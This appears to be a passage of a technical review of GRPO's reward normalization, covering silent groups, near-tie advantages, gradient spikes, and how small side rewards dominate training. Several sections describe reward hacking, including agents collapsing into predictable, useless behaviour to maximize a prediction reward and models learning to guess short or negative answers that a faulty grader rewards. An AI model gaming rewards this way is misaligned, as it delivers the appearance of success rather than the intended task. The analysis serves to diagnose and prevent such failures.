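where $k$ is the number of correct answers among $G$ independent samples. The fraction in front of $\nabla p$ is the difficulty weight that GRPO actually applies. Working it out for groups of eight gives the following.

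| Solve rate | Large-group weight | Weight at G = 8 | Share of the large-group update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.86 | 93% |
| 10% or 90% | 3.33 | 2.33 | 70% |
| 5% or 95% | 4.59 | 2.47 | 54% |
| 1% or 99% | 10.05 | 2.61 | 26% |

At a solve rate of 5%, the expected update is 54% of its large-group value, mainly because about 66% of groups of eight are silent, nearly all of them because every answer is wrong. The mixed groups make up for part of the loss. Their average multiplier is 0.35, compared with the large-group value of 0.22, so the expected update falls by 46% instead of 66%.

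The large-group weight grows without limit as the solve rate approaches 0% or 100%. A result in *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) implies that the weight in a finite group of size G instead approaches √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for groups of eight. A prompt with a 1% solve rate has five times the weight of one with a 50% solve rate in the large-group limit, but only 1.4 times the weight at G = 8.

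The difficulty weight disappears in groups of two or three. A mixed group of two always splits one to one, and a mixed group of three always splits two to one, so the standard deviation is the same for every mixed group of a given size. Dividing by it has the same effect as changing the learning rate, and the expected update follows the plain solve rate. GRPO favors very easy and very hard prompts only with groups of four or more.

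Bay and Yearick give a rule of thumb for the share of the large-group update that a group achieves:

$$1 - \frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}$$

The approximation works well for prompts of medium difficulty but overestimates the update where silent groups are common. At G = 8 and a solve rate of 5%, it gives 67% of the large-group update, while the exact figure is 54%. By the exact calculation, reaching 95% takes 11 answers per group at a solve rate of 50% and 69 at 5%. A trainer who wants to raise the plain solve rate has no reason to aim for 95%, because matching the arcsine objective more closely does not make the update a more accurate estimate of the solve rate's gradient.

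### Near-ties get full-sized advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap between rewards, as the earlier example of a 0.01 bonus showed. The same happens when one answer scores slightly lower than the rest. If seven answers score 1.00 and one scores 0.99, the lower-scoring answer gets an advantage of −2.645 and the other seven get 0.378 each. If the lower-scoring answer had scored 0, the advantages would have been −2.646 and 0.378.

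The general case takes one line. If $G-1$ rewards are equal and the remaining one differs by a gap $d$, then

$$\frac{|r-\mu|}{\sigma} = \frac{d\,(G-1)/G}{d\,\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

for the odd one out. The gap cancels. The result, √(G − 1), is also the largest advantage that any answer in a group of $G$ can have, whatever the rewards. It is 2.65 for groups of eight, 3.87 for groups of sixteen and 7.94 for groups of 64. A larger group therefore gives a lone near-tied answer a larger advantage. With a divisor of G − 1 in the standard deviation, the limit becomes (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 for groups of eight.

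The division also makes the multiplier on the whole update independent of the reward gap. With two reward values a distance $d$ apart, it is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for any nonzero $d$. In the example it is 0.331, the same as for seven correct answers and one wrong one. Without the division, the multiplier is 0.109 for a gap of 1 and 0.00109 for a gap of 0.01. The division therefore gives the near-tie 100 times as much weight, relative to a gap of 1, as its reward gap justifies. If 0.99 marks an answer that is a few words too long, GRPO penalizes the extra words as heavily as it would a wrong answer among seven correct ones, which creates an incentive to exploit the small reward term.

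Right-or-wrong rewards limit this effect. The standard deviation of a mixed group of eight lies between 0.331 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.51, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows. This limit does not apply to finer rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In that paper's training setup, which used graded rewards, removing the division led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward.

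*Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, reports a similar pattern. Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards amplified the advantages excessively when that standard deviation fell quickly during training, but training was stable with or without the division when it stayed high. The paper attributes the amplification to prompts whose answers were nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. With 0-or-1 rewards in groups of eight, however, such prompts cannot produce a tiny standard deviation, because the smallest nonzero value is 0.331. The explanation fits better where the rewards are finer-grained or the standard deviation is computed over a larger pool of answers.

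### What the small constant changes

Adding the constant $\delta$ to the denominator multiplies every advantage by $\sigma/(\sigma+\delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This halves the advantages when $\delta$ equals $\sigma$ and has little effect when $\delta$ is much smaller. The table shows the size of the advantage for one answer in a group of eight when its reward differs from the other seven. ModelScope uses the first value of $\delta$ by default, and *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* used the second.

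| Constant | Reward gap of 0.01 | Reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.645 | 2.646 |
| 0.0001 | 2.568 | 2.645 |
| 0.01 | 0.658 | 2.568 |
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 2.031 |

The constants usually added to the standard deviation guard against rounding errors. If one reward differs by 0.0000001 from others that should equal it, a constant of 0.000001 holds that answer's advantage to 0.085. A constant of 0.01 would cut the advantage from a reward gap of 0.01 to a quarter of its size, while reducing the advantage of a lone right or wrong answer by only 3%. It would make the same cut when the gap of 0.01 carried real information.

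As the constant grows, the denominator depends less on the group, and GRPO behaves more like an update without the division. Davis and Recht calculated the exact objective for right-or-wrong rewards, including the constant, and found that a larger constant moves the objective from the arcsine curve back toward the plain solve rate. The size of the update then depends more on the scale of the rewards. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* notes the same side effect for runs that turn the division off.

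### Mixed groups misjudge the solve rate

Only mixed groups contribute to the update, and on very hard or very easy prompts these groups are unusual. Take a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time. A mixed group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so its mean reward is at least 12.5%, more than twice the true solve rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* derives the average over all mixed groups:

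$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

For groups of eight, this gives an average of 14.9% when the true rate is 5%, and 85.1% when it is 95%. The error is small at 30%, where the average is 31.8%, and zero at 50%. The baseline is too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones, so estimating difficulty from mixed groups alone makes hard prompts look easier than they are and easy prompts look harder.

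The error changes the advantages unevenly. On the 5% prompt, subtracting the true solve rate would give a wrong answer −0.05 and a correct answer 0.95, before any division. In mixed groups, a wrong answer instead gets −0.145 on average, nearly three times the penalty, and a correct answer gets 0.831. The paper emphasizes this underweighting of correct answers to hard prompts, but its own formulas show that silent groups have little to do with it. The correct answer loses one eighth of its advantage because each answer's own reward counts toward the group mean, which shrinks the average centered reward by that fraction on every prompt.

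Silent groups also offset the excess penalty on wrong answers, because when all eight answers are wrong, none is penalized. Averaged over silent and mixed groups, a wrong answer to the 5% prompt gets −0.044, seven eighths of −0.05. Without the division, the expected update therefore still follows the gradient of the solve rate. Okonkwo and colleagues show that discarding silent groups only rescales the expected update.

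When the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation, the errors no longer cancel. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct answer to the 5% prompt would have an advantage of 0.95/0.218 = 4.36. In a group of eight, no answer's advantage can exceed 2.65, and correct answers to this prompt average 2.35, which is 54% of 4.36. The expected update falls short by the same proportion.

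*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* also tests a correction. The correction gives correct answers more weight and wrong answers less on prompts that look harder than the model's recent average, and does the reverse on easier prompts. Adding it to GRPO raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7. On a set of 500 problems sorted by difficulty, scores rose 3.4 points on the hardest problems and changed little on the rest. These results are consistent with the paper's account of the bias, but they don't show that reducing the bias caused the gains. The correction also puts more emphasis on rare successes, which could help even if every baseline were accurate.

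## What frequent ties do to a training run

A training step averages the updates from many groups, and a silent group adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the denominator. If a fraction $s$ of the groups is silent, the reward gradient shrinks to $1-s$ of the size it would have if every group were mixed. Its random error shrinks only to $\sqrt{1-s}$ of the all-mixed value, so the gradient is noisier relative to its size. With 43% of groups silent, the gradient falls to 57% and its error to 75%, which makes a batch of 64 groups about as informative as 36 mixed ones.

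Reports from 2026 give similar or higher shares of silent groups. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics with eight answers per group, and found that 28% to 45% of groups were silent. For a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the share was 41%. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition problems, where every answer in every group was wrong in about 70% of steps. Silent groups save little time because generating the answers takes most of the time in a training step.

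Most trainers use Adam or a variant, which partly masks the lost training signal because it divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If 70% of steps have no gradient, the average squared gradient falls to about 30% of its usual value, and each remaining step becomes about 1.8 times as large. These larger steps make up for some of the lost movement in the weights, but they don't restore the lost precision in the gradient estimates.

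### Why the loss and reward curves look healthy

A group's advantages sum to zero, so the clipped objective averages to zero before the first update on a batch, whether the group's rewards are mixed or all tied. The logged loss therefore contains almost no information about ties. Later updates on the same batch can change the loss, and Verma notes that a KL penalty can keep it changing even when the reward gradient is zero.

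The average reward is ambiguous too. A batch averages 0.5 if every group of eight has four correct answers, which gives the largest possible multiplier, but also if half the groups are all correct and the other half all wrong, which gives no update. The standard deviation over the whole batch is 0.5 in both cases, so a trainer has to compute it within each group to tell the cases apart.

### All-wrong and all-correct groups

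All-wrong groups are common early in training or whenever the prompts are too hard. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves. The advantages are zero in both cases, but the remedy for all-wrong groups is easier prompts or partial-credit rewards, while the remedy for all-correct groups is harder prompts or stopping the run.

The best-known report of the second problem is in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training system tested on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct kept rising during training. *DAPO* warns that this leaves fewer useful prompts in each batch and makes the gradient noisier, and it introduces dynamic sampling for that reason.

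He and colleagues counted both kinds in a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found that 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. They had chosen 500 training problems that the same model solved 30% to 50% of the time. At those rates, the formula for independent samples predicts that only 1% to 6% of groups of eight will be silent, far below the observed 40%. The paper does not explain the gap. If the problems were selected from a few attempts each, many would have been much easier or harder than intended. Different sampling settings could also have changed the solve rates. It is therefore safer to measure the silent share during the run than to infer it from how the prompts were selected.

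A run with a high all-wrong share can still be learning. Verma had drafted an order to stop the 32-billion-parameter run before noticing that the average reward on its mixed steps was 0.48 and that the model was learning from them. Another of Verma's runs scored zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model, which never produced a correct answer to reinforce. A short wait is enough to tell such runs apart. If 30% of steps are mixed and steps are independent, the chance of 20 steps in a row without a mixed one is below 0.1%.

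All-wrong groups can also come from a faulty verifier. In one of Verma's evaluations, a Qwen3 model's reasoning filled the 512-token limit before the model reached its final answer, and a fallback rule graded an intermediate number instead. In a training log, a group of correct but truncated solutions would look the same as a group of failures.

Verma proposes using the silent share to interpret a plateau in the reward. If most groups are silent, the reward has stopped providing a signal and needs changing. If rewards still vary within groups and the plateau is near a sensible ceiling, the model has learned what it can. This test can mislead when rewards are right-or-wrong. A model that solves every problem 95% of the time gets all eight answers right in 66% of groups, so the test would imply that the reward needs changing even though the model has mastered its training set. Separating silent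 groups into all-wrong and all-correct distinguishes the two cases better.

### Gradients that vanish and spike

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the harder MATH set. They recorded the norm (overall length) of the gradient at each step and marked norms below 0.01 as vanishing and norms above 5 as exploding. Both traces alternate between vanishing and exploding gradients, and the MATH trace has many near-zero steps after step 2,000.

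They attribute the near-zero steps to most groups in the batch having identical rewards, since the GRPO formula gives every answer in such a group zero advantage. They attribute the spikes to small changes in the model that turn a wrong answer into a correct one, which then gets a disproportionately large advantage.

The formula does not support that explanation of the spikes. Every mixed group has the same sum of squared advantages, and a group with one success has a smaller multiplier than an evenly split group (0.43 versus 0.50 in the groups of four that Wei and colleagues used). The first correct answer therefore takes a group from no update to an ordinary one. That change can look dramatic after a run of steps with no update, but it does not explain a norm far above those of other mixed batches.

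Since normalization limits the advantages, large spikes in the gradient norm probably come from other parts of the update. One possible source is the number of mixed groups, which varies a lot by chance in a small batch and makes the norm vary too. Another is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which tends to be larger when the answer contains tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

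Clipping also puts no upper limit on the loss from a wrong answer whose tokens have become more likely since sampling, because the minimum in GRPO's objective selects the unclipped term. This matters only when the trainer makes several updates on one batch.

The KL penalty can produce spikes as well. Differentiating GRPO's estimate of the divergence gives

$$\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

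so if the reference model gives a token 100 times the probability that the current model does, the token's log-probability gradient enters the penalty with a weight of −99, before multiplication by $\beta$.

Two details of the setup make the traces harder to interpret. The runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, with settings that multiply the matrices' output by eight. A norm of 5 in these runs is therefore not comparable to a norm of 5 in a run that trains all the weights. The GSM8K reward also depended on more than correctness. One of its five parts subtracted 0.001 for each extra character after the closing answer tag. One extra character could turn an exact tie into a near-tie with nearly full-sized advantages, so some of the nonzero gradients may have had nothing to do with correctness.

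It is also unclear how much harm the oscillation did. On GSM8K, plain GRPO improved at each of nine checkpoints, from 85.7% after 1,000 steps to 89.1% after 9,000. On MATH, accuracy stayed between 47% and 50% throughout, which could reflect missing gradients or a model near its limit. Wei and colleagues also tried clipping large gradients, which should have helped considerably if spikes were the main problem. That run finished at 88.6% on GSM8K, slightly below plain GRPO's 89.1% in the main results. The comparison table gives 88.2% for plain GRPO, but that entire row duplicates the results for a run with a different reward, so it may be a copying error.

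### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He and colleagues propose tracking silent groups with the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR), the fraction of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\sigma_j<\tau\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of groups, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation in group $j$, and $\tau$ is typically 0.000001. The rate takes almost no extra computation, because GRPO already computes each standard deviation. However, it counts nearly tied groups as active.

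To test whether the rate predicts results, the researchers trained 245 configurations, covering every combination of five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. They averaged the rate over the first 100 steps and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. The correlation was −0.785. A straight-line fit gave

$$\text{final accuracy} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \mathrm{ACR}_{100}$$

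with an R² of 0.617, meaning that the line accounts for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. An early rate 10 percentage points higher predicts a final accuracy about three points lower.

This correlation does not show that silent groups caused the lower accuracy. Larger models usually score higher before training and tend to have fewer all-wrong groups. Larger groups are silent less often, but they also give the model more answers to learn from at each step. The paper does not report the correlation within a single model size or at a fixed starting accuracy.

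Its main results suggest that starting accuracy matters a lot. The table below orders the six plain GRPO runs by average rate over training and lists each run's gain on MATH-500.

| Model | Average ACR | Before training | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.28 | 68.4% | 72.5% | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 60.8% | 65.0% | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.35 | 63.0% | 68.9% | 5.9 |
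| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 28.0% | 36.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.40 | 31.8% | 58.6% | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.45 | 6.8% | 24.6% | 17.8 |

The two 3-billion-parameter models had nearly the same rate of silent groups but finished 32 points apart, mostly because they started 35 points apart. Across the six runs, models with more silent groups gained more. The silent groups are unlikely to have helped, since weaker models had more room to improve and also more often failed every attempt in a group. These results show that a correlation between the rate of silent groups and final accuracy is weak evidence of how much a model learned from training.

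Experiments that vary one setting at a time give cleaner but mixed evidence. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied, from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the rate from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.5. Although He and colleagues conclude that a low rate is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, the temperature results support "not sufficient" without establishing "necessary". The researchers also added virtual samples to silent groups. Accuracy rose, but this changes the content of the update as well as the number of groups that contribute.

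The rate can still be a useful warning even if it doesn't cause the poor outcome. Someone comparing configurations of the same model could use it to drop the poor ones after 100 steps. For comparisons between different models, accuracy before training might predict the outcome just as well, and it is available earlier.

### Low reward variance in agents

Agents often receive graded rewards, so the rewards in a group may vary little without all being tied. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that play games, browse a simulated shop, search for information and write code. It sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and measured the gradient from the rewards separately from the gradient from the regularizers (the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output). The reward gradient grew with the variance, while the regularizer gradient was about the same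 in every bucket. The reward gradient was still substantial in the lowest bucket, even though the rewards there contained almost no useful information.

Normalization can produce exactly this. Suppose a reward is the sum of an answer's true quality, with variance $v_q$ across the group, and random scoring error, with variance $v_e$. Normalization keeps the advantages at their usual overall size, and the share of their variance that comes from error is

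$$\frac{v_e}{v_q+v_e}$$

If reward error has a standard deviation of 0.1, it accounts for 6% of the reward variance in a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4, and 80% in a group where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The second group still gets an update of ordinary size, but most of that update is noise.

*RAGEN-2* also derives an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, but the limit is too loose to prove the paper's point. It equals $\sqrt{G}$ times the standard deviation of the rewards divided by the standard deviation of the scoring error. The rewards include that error, so the limit can never fall below $\sqrt{G}$, which is 4 for the paper's groups of 16. The same proof works with the standard deviation of true quality in place of that of the rewards, and the resulting limit falls toward zero as real differences in quality disappear.

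The more direct evidence comes from an experiment with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model four times, each time updating it on only one quarter of the prompts, as ranked by reward variance.

| Prompts used | Range of reward variance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% |
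| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% |

The paper describes the decline as monotonic, but the lowest quarter did slightly better than the third. With 512 test prompts, random error could explain the differences within each half of the table, but not the gap of about nine points between the halves. The reward scheme may explain why the model learned so little from the bottom half. Solving a puzzle earns 10 points and each action subtracts 0.1, so the rewards in a group with no solutions are near-ties that may differ mainly because of how many moves the agent made before failing.

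This experiment manipulates variance directly, so it is better causal evidence than the 245-run correlation. It is weaker evidence about GRPO's division, because the main baseline in *RAGEN-2* is PPO and the paper does not name the algorithm used in the four runs. Prompts with different reward variance may also differ in difficulty, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

When the reward gradient is weak, the regularizers make up more of the update, and their effect is much the same on every prompt. *RAGEN-2* links this to template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still varies from sample to sample but depends less and less on the prompt. The paper detects collapse by using the model's own probabilities to measure how often the prompt can be identified from the reasoning. This measure fell before task performance did, while the usual measure of output variety stayed high.

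High reward variance is not always informative either. In a navigation game with random slipping, selecting high-variance prompts helped at moderate levels of randomness but not at 80% to 100%, where much of the difference between rewards came from luck.

### What to log at each step

*RAGEN-2* stops a run automatically if reward variance stays below 10% of its early average for five consecutive iterations. This rule would also stop a run in which the model had mastered its prompts, so it works best alongside separate counts of failures and successes. The following quantities help detect the problems above.

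| Quantity | Use |
|---|---|
| All-wrong share and all-correct share, logged separately | Shows whether prompts are too hard or too easy |
| Number of mixed groups in the batch | Gives the effective batch size and helps explain changes in the gradient norm |
| Share of groups whose reward range is below a task-specific tolerance | Catches near-ties that the ACR counts as active |
| Within-group standard deviation of each reward component | Shows which component is creating the differences |
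| Gradient norm before clipping, with the reward and regularizer parts separate if affordable | Shows whether a spike comes from the rewards or the KL penalty |
| Largest probability ratio and KL divergence | Identifies spikes caused by drift since sampling or from the reference model |
| Share of answers that are truncated or that the verifier cannot parse | Separates wrong answers from scoring failures |

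## How small side rewards take over when the main score is tied

Trainers often add a side reward to the main one, for example for brevity, formatting or accurate predictions, and give it a small coefficient so that it has little influence. This works in groups where the main score varies. If every answer in a group has the same main score, the answers differ only in their side reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales those differences up to the size that main-score differences would normally have.

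### Why the coefficient cancels

Suppose answer $i$ has main score $m_i$ and side reward $b_i$, and the trainer adds them as $r_i = m_i + \lambda b_i$ with a small coefficient $\lambda$. If all the main scores in a group equal $m$, the mean reward is $m + \lambda\bar b$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_b$, where $\bar b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of the side rewards. The advantage is then

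$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(b_i-\bar b)}{\lambda\sigma_b+\delta} \approx \frac{b_i-\bar b}{\sigma_b}$$

Both $m$ and $\lambda$ cancel out, so the update is almost the same whether the group is all wrong or all correct, and whether the coefficient is 0.1 or 0.001.

The side reward's coefficient matters again once the main scores differ. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one earns a brevity bonus, its advantage exceeds that of the others by 3.02, whatever the size of the bonus. If one of the other seven is instead correct, with a reward of 1, the short wrong answer's lead over the remaining wrong ones falls to 0.31 with a bonus of 0.1 and to 0.03 with a bonus of 0.01.

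Small side rewards don't take over if they tie as well, because every advantage in the group is then zero. If $\lambda\sigma_b$ is as small as the constant $\delta$ in the denominator, $\delta$ limits the size of the advantage. With two side rewards, multiplying both coefficients by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged, but reducing only one coefficient reduces that reward's influence relative to the other. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage is $\lambda(b_i-\bar b)$, which stays proportional to the coefficient.

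The share of groups whose main rewards are tied shows how much of the training a side reward can take over. With a solve rate of 10% and groups of eight, 43% of groups contain only wrong answers. These groups would otherwise give no learning signal, but a side reward that varies among the wrong answers produces a full-sized update unrelated to correctness in each of them. Reducing the side reward's coefficient weakens its effect only in the other 57%.

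### The Dark Room experiments

Wang tested this mechanism with agents that earned a side reward for predicting their next observation. The study lists 74 training runs, three of them unfinished. Fifty-two of the 74 runs used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and eight used WebShop, a simulated online store. Most of the others used a synthetic puzzle environment. Nearly all the models were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Wang preregistered the predictions by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one before the runs it covered had finished. Some were wrong, including the prediction that the largest model would collapse last.

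At each step the agent predicted its location, whether objects would be visible and the state of any container. A program compared the prediction with what the agent saw next and gave it an accuracy $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The side reward was the change in accuracy since the previous step, multiplied by $\lambda = 0.1$. Over an episode of $T$ steps these changes mostly cancel:

$$\sum_t \lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}) = \lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0) \le \lambda$$

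An agent could therefore gain at most 0.1 per episode from predictions, 1% of the reward of 10 for completing an ALFWorld task.

Outside the synthetic environment, where the baseline was already close to random play, eleven runs kept this reward at a fixed coefficient and left the division in place, and all of them collapsed. Nine were on ALFWorld, across all three model sizes and group sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and two were on WebShop. The collapsed ALFWorld agents reached perfect prediction accuracy but solved almost no tasks. One that Wang replayed visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that minimizes surprise would not stay in a dark room.

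The collapse is self-reinforcing. Early in training, every attempt fails in many groups, so the prediction reward determines their advantages. The policy then drifts toward predictable situations and solves fewer tasks, which produces more such groups. Their share rose from 50–60% to 100% in the run with groups of eight, but fell to about 25% in the baseline run.

The table compares runs of the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The middle column shows the average of the last six checks during training. The last column shows the final model's success rate on 140 games, for the runs where Wang measured it.

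| Training setup | Late in training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, $\lambda$ = 0.03 | 0.0% | – |
| Prediction reward, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 1.0% | – |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
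| Random reward with the same variance | 23.4% | – |

Removing only the division brought the agent back to baseline. The prediction reward did not help, since the run without it did slightly better. On the easier version of WebShop, removing the division raised success from 1.0% to 59.4%, close to the baseline's 60.4%.

### What the coefficient sweep can and cannot show

Reducing the coefficient $\lambda$ tenfold did not prevent collapse. The largest advantages in groups that failed completely were about 7.3 at $\lambda$ = 0.01, 9.1 at 0.03 and 7.2 at 0.1, with no trend.

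Advantages that large are possible only because the framework pooled rewards over steps. With the sample standard deviation (which divides by one less than the pool's size), the largest possible advantage is 1.5 in a pool of four rollouts and about 14 in a pool of 200 steps. Pooling over steps keeps the average squared advantage near 1 but lets a few steps have very large weights. It also bypasses the limit on the episode total, because the trainer normalizes each change in accuracy before the changes can cancel.

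The sweep is weaker evidence for the algebra than it appears, because agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action and this penalty entered the same pool. At $\lambda$ = 0.01 the prediction reward for one step could not exceed 0.01, so the penalty may have caused most of the spread. If one step in 50 received the penalty and nothing else varied, each penalized step would have an advantage of −7, about the size that Wang measured. A pool dominated by the penalty would also show no trend with $\lambda$. Wang acknowledges that the sweep cannot separate the effects of the penalty and the prediction reward, and did not record how much each contributed.

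Comparisons between runs provide stronger evidence. None of the baseline runs collapsed, even though they had the same penalty and the same division, so the penalty alone was not the cause. On ALFWorld, removing either the prediction reward, the division or the groups in which every attempt failed was enough to prevent collapse. Dropping those groups left the agent ten points below baseline late in training but only two points below on the 140 games, so it is unclear whether this fix really hurt performance.

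Results from other training algorithms suggest the same cause. GiGPO, which adds finer groups but still divides by the standard deviation within each group, collapsed. PPO and RLOO, which do not divide by a group's standard deviation, did not collapse. Neither did REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A batch usually contains some successes, so a tiny side reward rarely determines its standard deviation.

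WebShop shows that a small side reward can take over even without exact ties in the main score. It scores each purchase between 0 and 1 by how well the item matches the request, so groups rarely tie completely. Wang attributes the collapses there to main scores that varied too little compared with the prediction reward.

### Variance alone was not sufficient

To test whether any varying side reward would have the same effect, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, less than half the baseline, but never settled at zero. Amplified noise was enough to slow learning, but the full collapse also required a reward the policy could raise by changing its behavior.

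Those two conditions together did not always cause collapse. In one run, the agent earned a reward only when its prediction accuracy rose and lost nothing when it fell. This reward varied throughout training and the agent could influence it, yet success ended at 28.1%. A reward for recalling earlier facts also kept varying, and that agent matched the baseline on the 140 games. Wang suggests that collapse also requires a useless behavior that earns the most side reward, such as repeating one predictable action, but did not test this.

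Nothing Wang tried revived an agent once it had collapsed. Removing the division 70 steps after the success rate first reached zero produced no successes in the next 50 steps. The formula predicts this, because a policy that never succeeds has no success to reinforce. Slowly reducing the coefficient to zero after collapse also failed, but doing so before performance began to fall left the agent at 40.1%.

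A warning rule was triggered once three signs had all appeared: less varied output, prediction accuracy of at least 95%, and episodes close to the maximum length. It caught all three collapses in the test set 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs.

Wang also removed the prediction signal from the reward and used it as a separate training loss that teaches the model to write the correct prediction. At 4 billion parameters, all three runs beat their matched baselines on the 140 games. Training on shuffled predictions or random words did at least as well on average, so the content of the predictions did not cause the improvement. At 8 billion parameters, two of three runs with correct predictions collapsed to zero, even though this loss never passed through the division. The division therefore explains the failures of the prediction reward but not every collapse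 in the study.

Most setups had only one run, and all the comparisons used one model family and a quarter of the usual training budget. These limits cast little doubt on the collapse to almost zero, which recurred in eleven runs, but more on the smaller differences, such as the ranking of the partial fixes.

### Length discounts in all-correct groups

The same thing can happen when every answer is correct. Some trainers discourage long answers by multiplying the reward by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) point out in *Learning When to Think* that this factor breaks the tie in an all-correct group, and that GRPO then scales the tiny differences in reward up to full-sized advantages.

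If seven correct answers are equally long and the eighth is slightly longer, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, as in the earlier near-tie, and would get the same advantage if the discount were ten times as steep. More generally, when the total discount is small, $\gamma^K$ is close to $1-(1-\gamma)K$, so $1-\gamma$ acts as a coefficient on length and cancels like any other.

The reward is fine if the trainer wants shorter answers. When every answer in a group is correct, only length separates their scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation exaggerates that small difference. The damage should be more limited than in the Dark Room runs. Wrong answers score zero whatever their length, so a group with only wrong answers doesn't push the model toward shorter ones. If shortening starts to cause mistakes, the group becomes mixed and the mistakes count against the short answers.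 The main drawback is that problems the model has already mastered take up training that could go to harder ones.

Kassenaar and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose among three lengths of reasoning. On MATH-500, average length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The method therefore works without the division, but this result does not show how much harm the division would have done.

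### Several rewards in one sum

A side reward can also take over because pursuing it earns a higher total reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyze a model that can pursue either a correct answer or an easier side reward. Suppose a careful attempt is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while a quick guess is always short and correct 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity are worth one point each, the careful attempt averages 1.01 points and the guess averages 1.10, so an algorithm that perfectly maximizes the sum will learn to guess.

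GRPO's average update provably leads to the easier behavior from any starting point if the two rewards have equal weight and the side reward is more reliable. The proof also covers GRPO without the division. This failure can occur without ties, and the flaw is in the summed reward.

If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, instead of equal weights, the careful attempt averages 0.83 and the guess 0.19, so the sum now favors careful work. But in a group with no correct answers, only the brevity reward varies, so normalization cancels its 0.1 weight, and a short wrong answer gets the same advantage as it would with equal weights.

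Li and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems with two side rewards, one for answers under 200 tokens and one for negative final answers. The second simulates a faulty grader, since only about 5% of the problems have negative solutions. The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

| Reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
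|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Equal weights, no division | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Side reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

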